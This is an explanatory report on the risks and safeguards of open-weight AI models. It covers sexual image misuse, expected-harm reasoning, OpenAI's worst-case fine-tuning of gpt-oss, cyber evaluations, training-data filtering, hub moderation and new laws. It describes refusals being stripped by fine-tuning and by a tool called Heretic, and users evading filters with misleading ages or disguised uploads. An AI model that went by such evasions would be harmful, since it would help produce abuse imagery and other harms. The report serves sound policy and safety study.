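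Civitai gives some idea of how strong the demand is. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 add-ons and other altered models, most of them on Civitai, for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, and many were meant for making sexual images without the subject's consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic studied more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from the site and found that sexual content had grown disproportionately.

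These counts overstate the sexual share of image generation as a whole, because Civitai attracts people who want content that other hubs remove. But researchers can see the images posted there, whereas most erotic text stays in private chats, so the site is good evidence of strong demand for sexual content from open image generators. The counts are not a good guide to the sexual share of language model use, because language models can also write code, sort invoices and summarise contracts.

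Civitai's experience also supports the point about pay-per-view television. Demand for explicit AI-generated images helped make the site popular, but in May 2025 its card processor stopped handling payments because the site allowed such images. Civitai then lost its easiest way to charge for its services.

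## Whether safeguards should follow the commonest misuse or the worst

Civitai's card processor reacted to images that anyone could see on the site. A developer about to publish a language model's weights must also consider misuse that may never have happened. People who worry about open models have limited testing time and political goodwill, so they have to choose which harms to address first. They disagree about that choice, and facts about ordinary use resolve less of the disagreement than either side of the roleplay debate tends to assume.

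### Three views of what comes first

Some would start with safeguards against rare catastrophes, mainly biological weapons and large cyberattacks, because developers cannot take back a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Tse and colleagues argue that because developers cannot add controls later, they should act on worrying test results at a lower level of ability than they would for a closed model. But they expect the added danger at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

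Others would start with harms that already have victims: sexual images of children and of other real people, fraud, and damage to young or dependent users of chatbots. Many people in child protection take this view. Their evidence doesn't depend on forecasts, and if a safeguard works, the number of victims should eventually fall. Working to prevent a disaster that may never come also leaves less effort for helping these victims.

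*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a third answer, which is to judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. An assessment should name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The gaps didn't make those six studies wrong, but none of them could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

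Kapoor and colleagues assessed the added risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for software that finds security holes, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. One Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women by 2020, but open image generators let people with no skill make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop or phone.

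### The expected-harm calculation

The disagreement is easier to follow as a multiplication:

expected harm = number of users × share who misuse the model × added contribution × severity

The added contribution is how much the open model's existence raises a misuser's chance of success. It is zero if they would have been just as likely to succeed with a search engine or a closed chatbot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open model has ten million users. One in a thousand tries to commit fraud with it, and one in a million tries to make a biological weapon. Each fraud costs a household $5,000. A biological attack is 10 million times as bad, equivalent to $50 billion, which is still far less than COVID-19 cost the world.

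| Invented case | People who try | Added contribution | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Biological attack, weaker model | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Biological attack, stronger model | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Biological attack, stronger model, outbreak contained early | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

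People's usage habits are the same in every row. With the weaker model, fraud does twice as much expected harm as the biological attack. If the model gives an attacker ten times as much help, the biological attack does five times as much expected harm as fraud. If health authorities then contain the outbreak early, fraud again does more expected harm.

The number of users is the same in every row, so it raises or lowers all the totals together and cannot change their order. The table doesn't include the split between roleplay and programming, so the share of users who roleplay could rise from 20% to 80% without changing any figure. Usage data would affect the ranking only if they changed the estimate of how many people attempt each kind of misuse.

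Conversation logs can help estimate common misuse, but they are hardly any help with rare misuse. A researcher would need conversations from about three million people to have a 95% chance of including even one person from a group that makes up one in a million users. The demonstration site behind *LMSYS-Chat-1M* had 210,479 users, which gives a chance of about 19%. Even that figure assumes that a would-be attacker would type the plan into a website that published its logs.

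Researchers can learn almost nothing about the last two terms from logs. A prompt may show that somebody asked for malware, but not whether the code worked, whether the person could have found it elsewhere, or what they did with it.

People who put catastrophe first would also object to treating equal totals as equally urgent. If a model helps fraudsters more than expected, banks and developers can see the losses and adjust, but after a pandemic there may be no chance to adjust. One reply is that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost any restriction, and that the probability is usually a guess. Both the objection and the reply seem partly right. In the table, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten reverses the ranking, so it is worth a lot of effort to measure how much a model adds to the risk instead of assuming it.

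### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most serious public attempt to estimate worst-case misuse before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often a new open model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what a determined person could do after removing the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers instead trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

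The team easily removed the model's refusals with further training that rewarded compliance. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on a general science test did not drop. The team went on to train one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer security competitions, and kept both private.

They compared the results with OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

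The biology version of gpt-oss answered written questions very well but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the rest. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

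The security training achieved little. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Many of the failures had causes unrelated to hacking, such as the model wasting time, giving up too early and misusing its tools. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve three quarters of the professional-level competition tasks. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

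According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

The study has limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. They did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated gpt-oss's lead over them. That last flaw makes their conclusion about marginal risk more secure, but the others weaken their conclusion about how dangerous gpt-oss could be in absolute terms.

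OpenAI had cut some biology material in gpt-oss's training data roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not brought easy gains.

Others read the same results less favourably. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on one biology test, and that the best models came within five points of human experts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI set its own standard, which shifts over time, and answered to nobody outside the company. SecureBio helped with the testing but had no power to stop the release. Transformer adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability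 within weeks without comparable evaluations.

The bigger problem now is that the result is from August 2025, so it can't show that the open models of December 2026 are below High in biology. OpenAI's reassurance depended on gpt-oss being no better than o3, and the best open models have since caught up with o3. In Epoch AI's index of general ability, o3 scores 147, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 152. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, and general ability is not the same as skill in biology. OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025.

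### Small steps from a moving baseline

OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with open models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single developer, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is easy to get, but it becomes a problem when every developer reasons this way.

Suppose each new release makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the best earlier open model did. Every developer might call its own addition small, but after ten releases the attacker's chance would be 2.6 times what it was. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not decide on open releases by comparing them with earlier ones, because those can't be withdrawn either. Wallace and colleagues make nearly the same point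 about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these relative comparisons with the practice in older safety-critical industries, which usually set an acceptable level of risk and check whether a system meets it. The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* raises the moral objection that others doing the same thing is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives.

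These criticisms apply mainly to the baseline that includes other AI models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including ordinary web search, and a comparison with web search would have detected all ten of the small steps above. They also say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. The Safety Report adds, in their favour, that better defences can keep marginal risk low even while models improve.

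The formula also leaves out the harm that open models prevent. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open models at the level of ability it considers reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers outside the big companies can study them and the public can see what AI can do. It concedes that open models might also help outsiders build more capable systems.

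### How far open models trail

A common compromise is to keep open models somewhat behind closed ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which came out two days later. The article opposes making such a lag a general precaution. The protection a lag offers depends on its size, which several groups now measure.

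Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones count the days since a closed model first matched the open model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

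Two government bodies run their own tests, and both published reports in July 2026. The British AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate figure for the later GLM-5.3.

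| Who measured it | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
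| Barry, undated | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, given that they come from different tests and models. In 2025 the British institute had found open models six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, so the gap there seems to have narrowed. These comparisons all use closed models that outsiders could test, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

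The number of months by which open models trail closed ones is a poor measure of danger, because some months bring much larger advances than others. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the British institute had seen. An open model four months behind the leading closed model could be slightly weaker or, if such a jump happened in those months, much weaker.

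*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which the institutes estimate would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this result shows a threat to small, badly protected organisations more than to well-protected ones.

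These results update the judgement Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for security holes with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the strongest tools. The lag suggests that defenders still have a lead, but only of a few months, and that it helps only those who use the time to find and fix their own weaknesses. Attacks are also getting cheaper, which helps anyone who needs hundreds of attempts. The British institute estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with the comparable closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test.

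Biological misuse is harder to judge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. In 2024, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They also noted that information may not be the main obstacle. A good written answer still doesn't give anyone the materials or the practical skill.

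The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates 23% of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools, which are mostly not chatbots, as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. People worried about biological misuse might therefore do more good by looking at these tools than at another general chatbot, although a capable chatbot might be what lets a novice use them.

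CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help. No government has published a biology test of the 2026 open models as thorough as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

### Crime on the record

Criminals clearly use AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report, says that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for an attack. It is much less clear how much of this depends on open weights.

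*Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, treats the SentinelOne and Censys scan as proof of actual harm, including scams and child sexual abuse material. This claim goes further than the scan, which did not count crimes or victims.

Much of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that a member of a cybercrime forum wanted AI help with scam calls, and that another member recommended a program that removes refusals. It also reports that people have used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence. Cases like these show that people misuse both kinds of model, but not whether using an open model made a difference.

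Open models may often add little to the risk of fraud. A spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and closed models write persuasive emails too. An open model would add more if it let one person run thousands of tailored conversations that a closed service would have detected and stopped. That is plausible, and banks or police could investigate it by comparing cases, but counting uncensored models can't show whether it happens.

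### Images and text

The best-documented current harm comes from pictures and video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them removed, reported in January 2026 that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% fell into the most severe category under British law. The count covers only videos the analysts found and assessed, so the true number must be higher. Some of the rise may reflect where they looked, but a change this large leaves little doubt that the number of these videos is increasing.

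Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a report published in March 2025. About one in eight knew somebody who had been the target of a fake nude image, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. These figures cover images made with any tool, open or closed.

In these cases, Kapoor and colleagues' analysis supports those who want to deal with present harms first. The harm is severe, it has real victims, and open models add a lot to it. Some of the abuse videos are based on recordings of real children being abused, and those children are victimized again.

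However, these figures are about image and video generators. A text-only language model cannot produce such pictures, so a safeguard inside it would not have prevented them. People who cite the figures in arguments about language models are usually attributing the severity of one technology's harm to another. A developer who publishes a model that both writes text and makes images would make the reverse mistake by relying on evidence that text alone does less damage.

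Text can still harm real children. An adult could use a model to write messages that win a child's trust or threaten a victim with exposure. A private story about an invented child has no direct victim, and as far as anyone can tell, UpGuard's five scenarios were of this kind. Some countries, including Canada, prohibit certain written sexual material about children, while American child pornography law mostly concerns images. Those who want models to refuse such stories argue that the stories may reinforce a user's interest in abuse. Others have suggested that fiction could be a substitute for abuse. There is too little evidence about AI roleplay to choose between these claims, but developers can make models refuse such stories without waiting for more, because refusal takes almost nothing away from legitimate users.

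### Companions and dependent users

Facts about ordinary use matter a great deal when the harm is to users themselves. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice or assisting a suicide, are likely to increase with the number of users. These accidents don't require anyone to intend harm, so the second term of the formula becomes the share of users who are vulnerable. If twice as many lonely teenagers talk to companion characters, about twice as many are at risk. No one has a good count of how many people use open models for companionship.

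The most serious known cases involve closed services. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion site that used its own models. His mother sued, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The settlement doesn't establish what caused his death, but the case shows how serious the possible harm is.

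For adults, the evidence is mixed. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers had assigned people to different types of conversation, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with giving up AI assistants is better evidence of causation, though the effect was small.

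It's unclear what open weights add here, since companion sites existed on closed models and would presumably continue without open ones. Open models make such sites cheaper to start, and some operators may be too small to check ages or respond to a user in crisis. A person who runs a companion at home has no operator to do either, but also no company trying to keep them talking longer, and no one else can suddenly change or delete the character. Studies of companion users who run their own models could show which of these differences matters more, but the known studies cover people on commercial services.

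### Sexual fiction between adults

Most of the sexual use described so far probably involves one real adult and some fictional ones. If each instance does no harm, the total expected harm is zero, however many people do it. Those who want to call it misuse should bear the burden of proof, because people have written and read erotica for centuries, bookshops sell it openly, and a private story has no third party who could complain.

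There are good reasons to worry about sexual roleplay, but the harm depends on who is using the model and what they do with the text. Some users may come to prefer an endlessly agreeable character to other people, and some are children pretending to be adults. Others may model the fictional partner on a colleague or an ex, which becomes serious if they send the story to that person or to others. A companion can also make someone dependent without any sexual content, and a malicious story about a colleague can be cruel without it.

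Counting all of it as misuse has drawbacks, most directly that reviewers have less time for the conversations that matter. On the 2023 demonstration site, 62% of the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged included sexual content, so a team that reviewed every flag would have spent much of its time on erotica. If 95 of every 100 flagged conversations were harmless adult fiction, a reviewer who read 100 a day would find five that matter. If the tool could leave out the harmless ones, she would see 100 that matter in the same day.

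A reader who learns that Lin and colleagues' "malicious" applications were all for explicit roleplay or stories may also stop trusting the word in the next study, even one about ransomware. A broad label like the one 10a Labs' classifier gave to 25% of applications could have the same effect. Hobbyists who hear their stories described as cybercrime have little reason to believe the same people about biological weapons, and safeguards may need their help because they alter and share the models.

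The best argument for a developer to be cautious about adult fiction is that a model that writes it will sometimes misjudge whether a character is a minor. A story may never give the character's age, or may call a schoolgirl 18 in the first line to get past a filter. A company may prefer to refuse all sexual fiction, including acceptable stories, rather than risk writing sexual content about a minor, even if it doesn't believe adult fiction is harmful.

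## Where safeguards can act, and whether refusals drive users away

A company can enforce a rule against sexual fiction on its own service. But once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its refusals, so other safeguards have to act before the release or through a business or authority that the user deals with later. Each covers only some uses.

| Point of control | What it reaches best | Effect once the model runs on a private machine |
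|---|---|---|
| Training data | Misuse that needs rare knowledge, such as biological weapons | Lasts until somebody teaches or shows the model the missing facts |
| Release decision | Every use of a model that is still unpublished | None on earlier models |
| Model hub | Openly harmful models and casual users | None on files that people have already downloaded |
| Host or gateway | Misuse that is visible in requests, such as large-scale fraud | None |
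| Application | Harm to young or dependent users | None |
| Payments and age checks | Sites that charge, and users under 18 | None |
| Criminal law | Acts and possession that the police can discover | Still applies, but the police have to find the offender |

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays harmless if it never learns dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

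To find that material, they searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. The strict filter removed the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, passed those documents to a small classifier that put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

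The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and also ran a version that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

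The team imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main rival method.

The attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it longer would cost little. They think the text is harder to get than the computing power. The papers came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

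The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Adding the rival method made this harder, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and dangerous information in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right paper needs the model less, though a model might still help them understand it.

These models were small and lightly trained, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to make anything. Later studies are encouraging but used even smaller language models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. In a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that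 filtering removes more of the unwanted ability from larger models, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, where roughly halving some of the biology data made little difference. A large model can probably learn a lot from what remains, and the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more. Stricter filtering also has drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how hard it is to label documents accurately at this scale, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

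O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. It probably wouldn't work for sexual writing either. Training on ordinary novels gives a model most of what it needs to write a love scene, and hobbyists can add the rest with further training.

Filtering therefore suits the rare, severe misuse about which usage data provide the least information. A vaccine researcher might miss the filtered-out virology, but most users, such as roleplayers and programmers, would hardly notice and would have no reason to switch models.

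### What a hub can take down

Hugging Face forbids sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their work to make such material. For other adult content, Hugging Face offers a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which it describes as a pop-up that visitors can click through. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects designed for sexual material about minors or people who have not consented, and GitHub says it judges each project in context.

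These rules cover the harms with the clearest victims and leave most fiction between adults alone, which seems about right. Enforcing them is harder. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names.

Copying makes removal harder still. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them, but users had already begun saving copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded the copies to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so a moderator who searched there for a celebrity's name would have found nothing. The article also describes a separate website that users built so people could look up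 the originals.

The reporter traced the copies using a list of the deleted models that included a digital fingerprint of each file. A hub could check new uploads against such a list automatically, but a slight change to the file would defeat the check. The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Others may have survived elsewhere, but the ban probably made many of the models harder for a casual user to find.

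The same problem affects uncensored language models, since 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average. WYSU reports that the developer of Heretic, the program that removes refusals automatically, is working to keep it available if the hubs take altered models down.

Hugging Face has much more control over models that it runs itself, such as those in its "Spaces", which are free demonstrations that work in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. They found that only 3% checked outputs and none checked users' inputs.

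The researchers also set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or sexualise a person in a picture, and about 50 (6.7%) concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. That seems too confident, because someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, so a few persistent people could account for many of the requests. The figure also doesn't cover text. But even 50 such requests in a week, on a handful of unadvertised pages, are a good reason for the hub to check what people submit.

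### Hosts, applications and payment companies

A company that runs a model for others can look for abuse as it happens. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Hosts of open models could take similar steps. A gateway might also detect one account running thousands of near-identical conversations about a fake investment, a pattern that no safeguard inside the model would reveal. A cloud company that rents out a bare server usually cannot see this activity.

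Applications are the best place to protect users from harm to themselves, because an application's operator can check users' ages and respond to a user in crisis, while the maker of the underlying model can do neither after releasing it.

Payment companies can act faster than legislators, as Civitai's sudden change of policy shows. But they base their decisions on which businesses they want to be associated with, which is a poor guide to harm. A processor may drop a site for lawful erotica as readily as for fake nudes of real people. Processors also have no influence over free programs that people run on their own laptops.

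### Britain's law on image generators

Criminal law is the only control outside the model that applies to a private machine. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs, electronic files and services, so it would cover an image-generator add-on kept on a home computer. In August 2026, the official text still marked the offence as not in force.

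A host does not commit the offence if it did not know what a user had stored and removes the tool promptly once it finds out. This gives hubs a strong reason to act on reports, but little reason to search for such tools themselves.

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The factsheet mentions a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. Holding such tools is otherwise illegal, but the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold them for testing. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says that a separate offence covers tools for making intimate images.

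The child abuse offence covers only images, so it doesn't apply to a model that only writes stories. Britain separately prohibits possessing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. That would presumably cover instructions from a language model, but not ordinary fiction.

The police still have to find the tool. The Act gives border officers a new power to make a suspect unlock a phone or laptop, but their scan detects only images already in a police database, so it would miss a newly generated image and the model that made it.

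### Whether the European ban reaches text

The European Union's ban on "nudification" has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids selling, supplying or using AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or that make certain sexual material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

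According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the ban covers purpose-built applications and also systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties but not from its prohibitions, so the publisher of an open image generator could be liable.

It probably does not cover text. The clause on identifiable people refers to "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material", and a written story is not much like any of these. The clause on children takes its definitions from a 2011 directive, which concerns visual depictions and live performances. A companion application that speaks in a real person's voice might be covered, but an erotic story about that person probably would not.

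The Commission could still clarify the phrase "similar material" because its guidelines are a draft. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. The digital-rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and added it through the wrong process.

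The AI Act's duties generally don't apply to people whose use of a model is purely personal, so national criminal law matters more to them. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to punish people who make fake sexual images of others and share them publicly.

### The American debate over open weights

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models that answer dangerous questions. Afterwards Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". WYSU points out that the usual sources, Hugging Face and GitHub, are ordinary public websites.

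No broader restriction followed. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the six weeks since the first draft of its report. That line leaves out how close Washington came to a ban and why it decided against one.

A ban would have stopped American companies from publishing new weights, and might have stopped American hubs and hosts from offering foreign ones. But much of the supply comes from abroad. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those. A ban could have made the strongest future models harder to get and run, which matters for biological and cyber misuse. It would have done little about erotic roleplay, because models from 2023 already work for that.

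### What happened when services added filters

Many hobbyists argue that strict refusals on closed services backfire by pushing ordinary adults to models with no safeguards. This is true only if people leave because of the refusals and go to an unguarded model rather than another service with its own rules. Three well-known episodes give some idea of how often that happens.

The best version of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by Latitude, ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-3. In April 2021 Latitude added a filter against sexual content involving children, after OpenAI raised concerns. The filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and players learned that staff might read private stories that it flagged. Many said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

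Within about two months, a group of former players launched NovelAI, a rival that promised encrypted stories and no such filter. Its first models were fine-tuned versions of EleutherAI's open GPT-Neo. Other players started using KoboldAI, which they could run at home. Latitude later relaxed its policy and moved part of the game to an open model.

This is good evidence that a badly made filter can create demand for open models. But Latitude was trying to block stories about children, not adult fiction, and the players objected to the false alarms and the loss of privacy as well as to the refusals. A more accurate filter, with no one reading the players' stories, might have driven far fewer of them away. The usual accounts also don't give the number of players who left, or how many of those moved to NovelAI rather than giving up the hobby.

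Character.AI blocked sexual content on its closed models, and users protested loudly in late 2022 and early 2023. Volunteers trained Pygmalion-6B partly as a replacement. Yet Character.AI kept growing and had about 20 million monthly users by 2024. Many users could have left during that growth, but most users evidently tolerated the filter or did not care about it.

Some people who wanted explicit characters used closed models rather than open ones. Janitor AI opened in June 2023, and many of its early users connected it to OpenAI's closed models through their own accounts. They had already left another company's service with a filter and were now trying to get around OpenAI's.

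Replika, a companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children. Some users had thought of their companion as a partner for years, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide helplines. Researchers at Harvard Business School later analysed forum posts and found that many users were grieving. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

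Users recommended other companion applications to each other, and some of these applications ran on fine-tuned open models. They still had operators who could add safeguards. The Replika episode is evidence that suddenly taking away a companion can hurt people, but it is weaker evidence that refusals send users to models without safeguards.

In all three cases, the evidence is mainly complaints, new products and the dates when they appeared. It shows that some people moved and that filters encouraged hobbyists to build alternatives, but not what share of ordinary adults ended up with a model that had no safeguards.

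### What became of ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT would have tested the effect of loosening restrictions. If refusals drive adults away, allowing erotica should keep some of them or bring them back. But OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026, before launch, so there is no effect to measure. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the old restrictions applied (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

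The Next Web gives several reasons for the retreat. The model had been trained to avoid sexual content, and engineers had trouble getting it to write such content reliably. When they trained it on data that included sexual material, it also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers worried that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and some investors thought the idea would make too little profit to justify the risk.

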